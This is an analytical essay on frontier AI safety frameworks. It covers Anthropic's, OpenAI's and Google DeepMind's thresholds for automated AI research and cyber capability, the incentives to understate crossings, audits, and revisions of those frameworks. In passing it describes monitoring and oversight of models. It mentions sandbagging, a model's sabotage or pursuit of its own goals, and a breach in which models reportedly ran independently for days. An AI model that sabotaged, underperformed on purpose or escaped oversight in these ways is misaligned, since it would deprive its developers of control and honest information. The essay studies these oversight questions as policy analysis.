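The available results were mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated cyberattacks, compared with eight for its predecessor, which the system card described as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in a set of realistic, multi-stage attack scenarios from the security company Irregular.

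A finding of long-range autonomy could have forced OpenAI to build better safeguards quickly or limit its own use of the model. OpenAI's framework allows it to argue that a model is safe because it lacks autonomous abilities, but it would have had to make that case in a formal safeguards report. The company was already monitoring internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and it admits in the system card that this monitoring would not have been adequate for such a report.

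OpenAI thus had a motive to conclude that the model hadn't crossed the threshold, and there was enough ambiguity for it to do so. No public evidence shows that its staff privately believed the model had long-range autonomy, and the company disclosed the weaknesses in its own tests. The dispute clearly illustrates the incentive, but doesn't establish that OpenAI understated anything.

#### What happened next

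The California Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action or court ruling on the allegation appears to be public.

The argument revived after the Hugging Face breach in July. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026). The models reportedly operated independently for days, but they were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so their behaviour doesn't show that OpenAI misjudged that model in February.

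Several safety experts also thought the July models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. OpenAI had promised to halt development at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this. Johnston acknowledged that the definition of "Critical" was open to dispute, because it refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the models might not have demonstrated the most severe kind.

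In August, OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused some work on the model and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security measures. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began another revision of the framework. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes declare that a model has crossed a threshold even when doing so is expensive. But the announcement came a month after a public breach that would have made it much harder to defend a finding that the model was below the threshold.

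### What an Illinois auditor could test

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* explains that each year an independent auditor must assess whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The company must publish a summary and give regulators a redacted version of the results.

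An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required similar annual audits from 2030, with a summary for the Attorney General (bill history in CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). Legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed.

If the Illinois duty had applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have checked whether OpenAI ran the tests it had promised, whether the Safety Advisory Group saw the results, and whether the required safeguards were in place. With access to the test records, the auditor could also have checked whether OpenAI kept its framework's commitments on elicitation, which are to test models at their most capable settings, with the best available supporting software and with a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests.

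The determination itself would be much harder to audit. OpenAI's framework bases it partly on "holistic judgment", so an auditor could confirm that the right people made the judgement but could not show that it was wrong. On the disputed safeguard, the auditor would have had to choose between two readings of the framework while working for a company that preferred one of them. The developer hires the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. Nothing in the published summaries of SB 315 suggests that anyone assigns auditors at random or repeats their checks.

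Auditing also cannot make up for an undemanding framework. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework, because it designed the framework to be easy to satisfy. For research automation, an audit would help most if the framework specified in advance how to calculate the baseline and the acceleration factor. The auditor could then repeat the calculation from internal records and notice if the company had left out an inconvenient measure.

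### The federal accord

The federal government relies on voluntary agreements with AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On 3 December, officials and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. The companies are due to hire external safety auditors by the end of that month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Control standards and board reviews are due in January, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will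 hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies may therefore choose their auditors before they settle the standards those auditors will apply.

The accord is nonbinding, so it does not penalise a company that understates a capability to its auditor. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering turning it into binding regulation. The effect on the state laws would depend on the regulation's details. Illinois can accept equivalent federal requirements in place of its own, including for audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI developers altogether, and in March 2026 it asked Congress to override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. If Congress agreed, developers could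 lose their legal duty to follow their own thresholds, and the first audit under Illinois's law might never take place.

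## What company frameworks count as automated AI research, and what crossing costs

California can fine an AI company for ignoring its own thresholds, and the EU's code lets the company reuse them, so the wording of each company's framework matters a great deal. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have a threshold for AI that can do the work of their researchers. Each also has a threshold for the pace of research, set at twice the earlier rate at Anthropic, five times at OpenAI, and a "substantial" acceleration at Google DeepMind.

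### Anthropic: replacing the researchers or doubling the pace

The current version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. Its research threshold covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. These fields include energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now, the company tests its models only on AI research, where it expects them to be strongest and finds their ability easier to measure.

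Anthropic can reach the threshold by either of two routes. The replacement route requires it to conclude that its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. If those staff cost $500 million a year, models that could replace them for $2.5 billion would count. The company doesn't have to replace anyone, but unless it hands over the work, it can only extrapolate from smaller tasks. Models that wrote all the code and ran all the experiments but couldn't tell which experiments were worth running would not qualify on this route, however much they sped up the research.

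The acceleration route covers that case. It applies when Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress, and automation is a plausible cause. In the policy's example, the ninefold gain of a baseline year becomes 81-fold, not 18-fold, because progress compounds. If G is the gain actually made in a year, then

acceleration factor = log G ÷ log 9.

An 18-fold gain gives a factor of only 1.3.

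By the same formula, doubling researchers' productivity is a much smaller achievement than doubling the rate of progress. If algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research labour when the computing power for experiments stays fixed, as Cotra assumed, then doubling researchers' output makes algorithmic progress about 1.4 times as fast. It doesn't increase the half of the annual gain that comes from extra training compute.

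| What happens in the year | Gain from compute | Gain from algorithms | Total gain | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Researchers' output doubles | 3× | 4.7× | 14× | 1.2 |
| Algorithmic progress doubles | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Algorithmic progress triples | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |
| Overall progress is five times as fast | 3× | 19,683× | 59,049× | 5 |

Anthropic compares its current pace with two others, the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. The pace must have doubled relative to both. If the expected rate were ninefold a year but the company had once sustained 12-fold, crossing the threshold would require a 144-fold year. An 81-fold year would be double the expected pace but only about 1.8 times the fastest past pace. Staff who wanted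 to avoid a crossing could look for an unusually fast period in the company's past to use as the comparison.

Anthropic also has to consider what caused the doubling. If compute grew 27-fold in a year and algorithms improved threefold, the combined 81-fold gain would be twice as fast as the baseline, but the cause would be a very large purchase of chips. The policy excludes acceleration from more compute, more staff or a general rise in productivity. The threshold is met only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, in a way that makes even greater acceleration likely.

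AI could therefore be responsible for half of Anthropic's progress without the company reaching the threshold. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the annual gain from ninefold to threefold, but research done by AI kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace relative to what it would otherwise have been, but progress would be no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic states that it would not count this, because other causes might keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up. That reason is fair if the threshold is meant to detect runaway progress, but less reassuring if the shortage could suddenly end.

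The policy names no test that would settle any of this, and Anthropic admits it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The threshold counts as unmet by default, although automation need only be a plausible cause.

### What a crossing obliges Anthropic to do

The policy sets out Anthropic's plans alongside stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's plans include the security projects and logging described earlier. The company would use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by human or AI insiders, and training data that conflicts with the public document describing how Claude should behave.

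The recommendations go much further. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that using or stealing its models would not make anyone significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even a team backed by a leading state. It should be able to argue the same about its own insiders, including the chief executive, and to show that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation.

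Anthropic commits itself to the plans but not to the recommendations. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. This is a serious argument, and it also greatly reduces what the company must do if it finds that it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic commits staff time and computing power, although by its own account the situation calls for something that might take years to build.

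#### Outside review

The policy calls a model "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. A full outside review is then mandatory only if the risk report is also "significantly redacted".

Different people control these two conditions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions are significant, so the chief executive cannot block that finding. The capability condition has no such arrangement. If the company concludes that its model falls short, only the trust can force a review, through its separate power to request one.

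The review should cost little money, so a company that wanted to avoid it would be more worried about embarrassment than expense. The trust has to approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, with only legally required redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish whatever they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

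#### Sign-off and staff access

At Anthropic, subject experts draft each risk report and ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the trust, along with the internal criticism. The board and the trust have to approve the report themselves only when the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make the danger largely unavoidable.

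At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted report. Other staff with regular clearance see a lightly redacted version, although before July they were entitled to the full one. Anthropic attributes the change to its rapid growth and the sensitivity of some of the evidence. Both are good reasons, but evidence about the pace of research is among the most commercially sensitive the company holds, so the lightly redacted version may leave it out.

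#### When Anthropic would delay

Having a highly capable model obliges Anthropic to slow down in only two situations. The first is when it has the clear lead over competitors described earlier. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic promises to match their level of safety and to delay development and deployment until it does. If a single competitor adopts one better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

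Neither promise of delay applies if Anthropic is in a close race with at least one careless rival. Anthropic can also continue if it is unsure about its competitors, since it has to stop only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about them. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and the policy allows this, but the company would make that decision at the time.

### OpenAI: an assistant for every researcher, then five times the speed

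OpenAI's capability levels for AI self-improvement are in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. OpenAI (2026) described that framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it published a separate document for regulators in May 2026. The newer document has risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but none specifically for AI self-improvement.

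A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. If such an assistant doubled each researcher's output, the acceleration factor would be about 1.2 on the assumptions used above, so High is probably well below Anthropic's threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on the blog AI Lab Watch, calls High "not too high", arguing that models below it are not frightening in this respect.

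Stronger security is the only specific safeguard the framework calls for at this level, whereas High ratings for biology and cybersecurity also call for protection against misuse before release. OpenAI treats High as a milestone by which it should have made good progress on the larger investments it will need later. A High rating does not block a release, and OpenAI released a model at this level for the first time in November (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thought the extra monitoring and alignment checks had some value but would not be enough if it mattered most.

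The Critical threshold is far more demanding. OpenAI defines it as fully automated AI research, shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is several months of generational improvements, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, each made in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is a generation every four weeks, which implies that one took about 20 weeks in 2024.

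After 16 weeks at this pace, OpenAI would have built four new generations and made as much progress as it used to make in 80 weeks. Anthropic would have to act when progress reached twice its baseline rate, and could act on a forecast. The comparison is rough because the two companies use different baselines and measure different things, but a fivefold speed-up is much larger than a twofold one. Under the assumptions in the table above, a fivefold speed-up means about nine years of algorithmic progress in one year.

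If a model reaches the Critical threshold for self-improvement, OpenAI's framework requires the same halt as it does for cybersecurity. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, which the framework does not describe.

#### How OpenAI decides

Every model OpenAI's framework covers goes through automated tests before release. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, then reviews the results. If the model stayed below those scores, the group may conclude that it has not crossed the threshold. The group can also decide that the model has crossed it, or ask for a deeper investigation, which might involve expert testers or outside evaluators.

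The scores inform the decision but don't determine it. The group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject them, and a board committee oversees leadership's decisions. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits on very sensitive material. A summary gives them much less information than the unredacted report Anthropic promises to at least 200 people, so they are less likely to notice an understatement.

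The framework does not state how sure OpenAI must be. It treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and OpenAI commits to accounting for that uncertainty. In August 2026, OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework does not require OpenAI to apply the same rule-out standard to self-improvement.

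#### Criticism of the Critical level

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the red line is too permissive and too hard to measure. Models are already superhuman at some narrow research tasks, so OpenAI needs to explain what more, if anything, it means by a superhuman research scientist. The article also objects that OpenAI certifies its own results, and proposes that independent bodies decide whether the line has been crossed. The system card for GPT-5.5 named outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming on tests), but none for self-improvement.

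Both complaints are reasonable, but they apply unequally to the two indicators. Someone could try to calculate the fivefold speed-up from release dates and test scores, but it comes late. The superhuman researcher could give an earlier warning, though two honest assessors might disagree for months about whether a system qualifies. A company that wanted to avoid halting could treat the superhuman researcher indicator as unproven and wait for the speed-up.

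The Critical threshold for cybersecurity had a similar problem after the Hugging Face breach. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that if the models involved had not reached the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how it worked.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. This partly answers the complaint about self-certification, but judging whether monitoring works is different from judging whether AI has automated research.

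#### What a Critical finding has cost so far

The only evidence of how reaching Critical affects a company's work in practice comes from cybersecurity. After its 7 August announcement about Astra, OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet its new security controls. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The company attributed the slowdown to both the Astra results and the Hugging Face breach, so the Astra results were only part of the cause.

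OpenAI estimated that ongoing monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that new Astra models had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use them, and that their use was restricted at first.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. Reaching Critical had meant a costly month and permanent overheads. Given the word "halt", a reader of the framework might have expected a longer interruption. OpenAI's written rules also still lag behind its practice. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and the company was still working on a framework to codify this.

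A Critical finding for self-improvement would probably set OpenAI back more than one for hacking. OpenAI could reduce the danger from a model skilled at hacking by isolating and monitoring it, but the danger from automated research is that the company's oversight cannot keep up, and the obvious remedy is to slow down. A pause also sacrifices more progress as research accelerates, because four weeks at five times the 2024 pace produce as much as 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The company would therefore lose the most from pausing when its evidence of a crossing was strongest.

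OpenAI would also be halting something it had set out to build. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* puts an automated AI researcher first among the company's goals, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports a target date of March 2028. OpenAI told Kahn that its AI agents already do about three days' work for every day its human researchers do. An automated researcher need not be superhuman, so OpenAI could reach its goal without reaching Critical, but the two are close enough that someone would have to decide whether it had reached Critical as well.

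### Google DeepMind: two research levels and an alarm

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level when Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it could fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

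Google's acceleration level requires that a model has already sped up AI progress, so Google could rightly conclude that a newly trained model was below the level on the day it started work. Anthropic's rule would count the same model if the company expected it to double the pace of progress. Google's framework also doesn't define "substantially," although an earlier version gave a doubling as an example.

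Google's automation level resembles Anthropic's replacement route but has a much stricter cost limit. A model that did a $10 million team's work for $40 million would pass Anthropic's cost test and probably fail Google's. Google's phrase "any team" most naturally means every team one might pick, but on a looser reading, automating one small team's work would be enough.

Google addresses the risk of noticing too late by setting alert thresholds, which are scores on early-warning tests. It tries to set them low enough that a model below them should not reach the full level before the next round of testing. A model that exceeds one gets a closer assessment, and Google's internal governance bodies consider how to respond. Suppose the full level corresponded to a score of 80 and models usually gained 15 points between rounds. An alert threshold of 60 would leave a small margin, but if the threshold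 were 75, a model just below it could reach the full level before the next round.

Admitting an alert commits Google only to further work, not to concluding that the model has reached the capability level. That should weaken the motive to understate at the early stage. But the burden of proof still favours the company, because a model that stays below the alert threshold counts as below that level, and Google chooses both the tests and the scores that trigger an alert.

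If a model reaches one of the full levels, Google's framework recommends stronger protection against theft, with more protection at the automation level than at the acceleration level. Google also expects to make a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. For research models, it expects to do this for large-scale use inside the company as well as for release. Reaching a level triggers no fixed delay, so the burden on Google depends on how long the safety case takes and whether its own reviewers accept it.

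### Companies without a research threshold

Meta's February 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's August 2025 framework covered malicious use and loss of control. Neither had a threshold for automated AI research. Amazon's framework had one, for AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models. A company without such a threshold makes no formal determination that it could understate, and its framework adds no requirements however fast its research becomes.

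### The costs in order

The table runs from the cheapest finding to the most expensive.

| Finding | What follows | What the company has to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Google: a model exceeds an alert threshold | Closer assessment and a planned response | Little, once it has chosen the tests and scores |
| Anthropic: an internal model poses significantly greater research risks than any already analysed | A published analysis within 30 days | How much greater counts as significant |
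| OpenAI: High for self-improvement | Stronger security; release can go ahead | What a good engineer's help is worth |
| Google: a model reaches a full research level | Stronger security and a safety case, including for large-scale internal use | What counts as substantial acceleration, or as a team's whole job |
| Anthropic: threshold met in a close race with a careless rival | Security, logging, alignment and testing projects; outside review if the report is significantly redacted | The baseline, the forecast and AI's share of the speed-up |
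| Anthropic: threshold met with a clear lead, or when all relevant rivals can show strong safety | The same, plus delay until its safety is good enough or, in the first case, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead | All of the above, and how rivals are doing |
| OpenAI: Critical for self-improvement | A halt until it has specified adequate safeguards | What makes a research agent superhuman |

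The motive to understate should be strongest at OpenAI's Critical level, which has the most severe stated consequence and one of the vaguest definitions. The motive would be weaker if OpenAI's staff expected another pause of a few weeks, as with Astra, and stronger if they thought competitors would use the time to overtake them. OpenAI would probably be most tempted to understate by delaying. It could truthfully report that the fivefold pace had not yet lasted several months, even as evidence for a superhuman researcher accumulated.

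Anthropic has a modest motive to deny a crossing when rivals are close and at least one is careless. The motive is stronger when Anthropic has a clear lead, but it could then avoid the delay just as effectively by overestimating a competitor's progress and concluding that the competitor was not far behind. It would not have to say anything false about its own models. Outsiders can see even less of the evidence for that conclusion, since some of it concerns other companies' unreleased models.

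## Changing the threshold or its consequences

A company that wants to avoid the burdens of crossing a threshold can redefine the threshold or reduce what its framework requires after a crossing. It can then report its models' capabilities accurately instead of understating them.

The same incentive can lead a company to change either the threshold or its consequences. In the invented example used earlier, declaring left the company a net 80 worse off, while silence left it 30 worse off on average. If the company cuts the burden of crossing from 100 to 40, declaring leaves it only a net 20 worse off and becomes the better choice. The public gets an honest finding, but loses more than half of the safeguards that the finding used to trigger. If the company instead raises the threshold above its model's capabilities, it has nothing to declare and faces only whatever criticism the change attracts.

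Redefinition is easier to spot than understatement because anyone can compare the old and new public texts. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online and provides marked-up copies for several smaller revisions, though not for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite. But outsiders can't tell what the company's staff knew about their next model when they changed the wording.

### Anthropic's revisions up to 2025

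Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023. Six of the eight revisions changed its thresholds for autonomy or AI research, or what those thresholds required. Until 2026, the policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 security was meant to stop non-state attackers from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and ASL-4 security was meant to stop states as well.

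| Revision | Before | After | Effect on crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Ability to replicate autonomously triggers stricter safeguards | Reaching it will "prompt additional evaluation" and faster preparation | Cheaper |
| March 2025 | Research thresholds grouped together | Separate levels for automating "an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" and for "dramatic acceleration" | The lower level costs less to cross than the upper one |
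| May 2025 | ASL-3 security excludes only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders | Cheaper |
| February 2026 | Two research levels, with required safeguards | One level, to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", with company plans and industry recommendations | Harder and cheaper |
| April 2026 | The February wording | "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, or models that could replace all research staff | Harder on one reading, but with a second route |
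| July 2026 | Progress doubles compared with "the rate we'd expect", and "could lead to even greater acceleration" | It must also double "the fastest rate of extended progress", and it "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" | Harder |

Anthropic explained the October 2024 change by saying that it had used the replication threshold as a trigger while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought the abilities it had first considered called for ASL-3. The same revision added a threshold for AI research and required the company to show that its models were far enough below its thresholds, so the policy became stricter in some ways and looser in others.

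Anthropic also admitted breaking some of its old rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy. The new version extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Relaxing a rule just after breaking it looks bad, but the company disclosed the lapses itself and gave a sensible reason for the longer interval, that testing so often left too little time to test well.

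In March 2025, Anthropic separated the two research levels and dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it developed models that needed the level below. Anthropic argued that capability thresholds don't come in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. But the old promise also prevented Anthropic from fitting a test to a model, because it had to write the test before it had a model near the threshold.

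The timing of the May 2025 insider exclusion is harder to defend. It took effect on 14 May, and Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards later that month. Anthropic argued that the relevant biological risk came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, which theft by a few employees would barely affect. For AI research, it argued that the danger at the lower threshold was sabotage by the model, not theft. These reasons are plausible, and people read their own rules more closely as a deadline approaches. But the change relaxed the standard just before Anthropic had to meet it.

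### The February 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 removed the lower research threshold. The remaining test is whether a model can compress two years of progress into one, which GovAI notes is how Anthropic had previously specified the upper threshold. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher without doubling the pace of progress would have crossed a threshold under the old policy, but not under the new one.

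Anthropic also changed the consequences of reaching the threshold. Under the May 2025 policy, Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security at the upper threshold and described the whole policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, Anthropic moved security of roughly that strength into its recommendations for the industry and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept the ASL-3 protections already in place and added the risk reports and the roadmap of safety goals.

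Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold, but admitted in the same note that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Anthropic then abolished the threshold just as it was losing the ability to show that its models were below it.

By then, however, crossing that threshold would have required fairly little extra work. It required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had already activated, and a written case for how the company had addressed the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The company had a much stronger motive to avoid crossing the upper threshold, where the required safeguards did not yet exist.

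GovAI reports that Anthropic justified the rewrite by arguing that the prospect of very costly safeguards, or even a pause, had discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. Because this account comes from Anthropic itself, it is strong evidence of a motive to understate capabilities, but it doesn't show that Anthropic acted on that motive.

The old promise to pause was also weaker than many people thought. According to GovAI, the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Since the rewrite, Anthropic starts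 from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead, whereas before it started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were careless.

### Two changes to the doubling test

Anthropic said that the April 2026 revision was a clarification prompted by readers and did not significantly change the policy's substance, but the policy's changelog referred to "some substantive changes" to the research threshold.

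The revision ruled out the easier reading of the threshold, under which doubling researchers' productivity would have been enough to meet it. But Anthropic also added the replacement route and let an expected doubling count before it had happened. The change therefore did not consistently favour the company.

April's wording also changed the baseline. February's test used the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024, while April's used the hypothetical rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. This raised the question of whether the threshold would be crossed if progress were steady or slowing but would have been far slower without AI. In July, Anthropic said it would not, and added the comparison with its fastest sustained rate.

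To illustrate the difference, suppose the fastest sustained gain was ninefold a year. The acceleration factor is again the logarithm of the actual gain divided by the logarithm of the baseline gain.

| What happens in the year | Gain expected without AI | Actual gain | Factor against expected rate (April and July) | Factor against fastest past rate (July only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI offsets a slowdown and progress holds steady | 3× | 9× | 2 | 1 |
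| AI partly offsets a slowdown and progress slows | 2.45× | 6× | 2 | 0.8 |
| AI more than offsets a slowdown and progress speeds up | 5× | 25× | 2 | 1.5 |
| AI doubles the pace with no slowdown | 9× | 81× | 2 | 2 |

All four years contain the doubling that April's test required, but only the fourth meets July's test. Anthropic wanted the threshold to detect "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". Its explanation, that other causes might keep cancelling out the speed-up from AI, applies to the first two rows.

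That explanation doesn't cover the third row, where AI has raised progress to about one and a half times the fastest pace the company has ever sustained without it. July's wording also excludes that year, unless Anthropic expects the pace to reach a doubling. The new wording therefore excludes more than the stated reason for it requires.

The July revision looks less like a retreat, though, when compared with February's wording. Steady progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace would not have met February's test either, so Anthropic was partly restoring a historical comparison it had removed in April.

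The other July edit, from "could lead" to "seems likely to lead", also made the threshold harder to cross. A company that saw a 30% chance of further acceleration could have met this part of the test in April but would probably have failed it in July. Neither edit changed the consequences of crossing the threshold.

The July wording took effect one week before 15 July, the date of the models that METR later thought might plausibly have crossed the threshold. Any acceleration that meets the stricter July test would also have met April's, so a crossing would have been at least as plausible under the old wording. In November, Anthropic declared that the July test had been met.

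### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI has a way to reduce the cost of crossing without rewriting its thresholds. As OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains, the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first meet four conditions:

- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape has changed
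- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- conclude that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The public acknowledgement makes the clause harder to abuse in secret. But OpenAI judges the other conditions itself, and the third is easiest to meet when a rival has already made the world more dangerous, because another risky model then adds less risk. GovAI raises a similar concern that Anthropic's old exception would have encouraged the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

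It is unclear how the clause would work for AI research automation, because it applies when a rival releases a system, and a company can speed up its research with models it never releases. OpenAI might know that a competitor was automating its research carelessly and still have no release to cite.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium risk". The new framework allows the release of a model rated High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a phrase that leaves OpenAI to decide how much risk may remain. Experts disagreed about the update. Several praised the company for publishing it voluntarily, but the review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be.

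The same update put long-range autonomy and autonomous replication into "research categories", for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests. These categories have no High or Critical level, so a model cannot formally cross a threshold in them. OpenAI therefore released GPT-5.3-Codex without a threshold for the ability central to the California dispute.

OpenAI began revising its safety framework in August 2026, after its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The timing invites suspicion, but the evidence favours the view that OpenAI was applying what it had learned rather than evading its own rules. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold under the existing framework, the first of its models to do so.

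Google DeepMind made a smaller change when it stopped using a doubling as its example of "substantial" acceleration. This gives the company more room to decide where the threshold lies, without clearly raising or lowering it.

### Retreat or repair

Critics see these revisions as a retreat that sped up as models approached the thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many previous commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Such a commitment has little value if the company can withdraw it when stopping becomes expensive.

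Anthropic's own statements partly support this criticism. In May 2025, Anthropic described the safeguards in its policy as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Nine months later, it wrote that the safeguards for higher levels "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". Anthropic had left most of these higher safeguards undefined, so it may have underestimated in good faith how difficult they would be. It also pointed to a RAND report that described the strongest level of security as "currently not possible".

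The companies have two main replies. One is that they wrote the early thresholds before anyone knew how to write good ones. Anthropic pointed to the "zone of ambiguity" around its biology thresholds. Keeping a bad threshold for consistency could waste effort on harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

The other reply is that a company that stops alone may not reduce the overall risk, depending on how close its rivals are and how careful they would be. A six-month pause mostly changes who is in front if a reckless competitor is a month behind, but it could provide useful time if the nearest competitor is a year behind or would slow down too. In the February policy, Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

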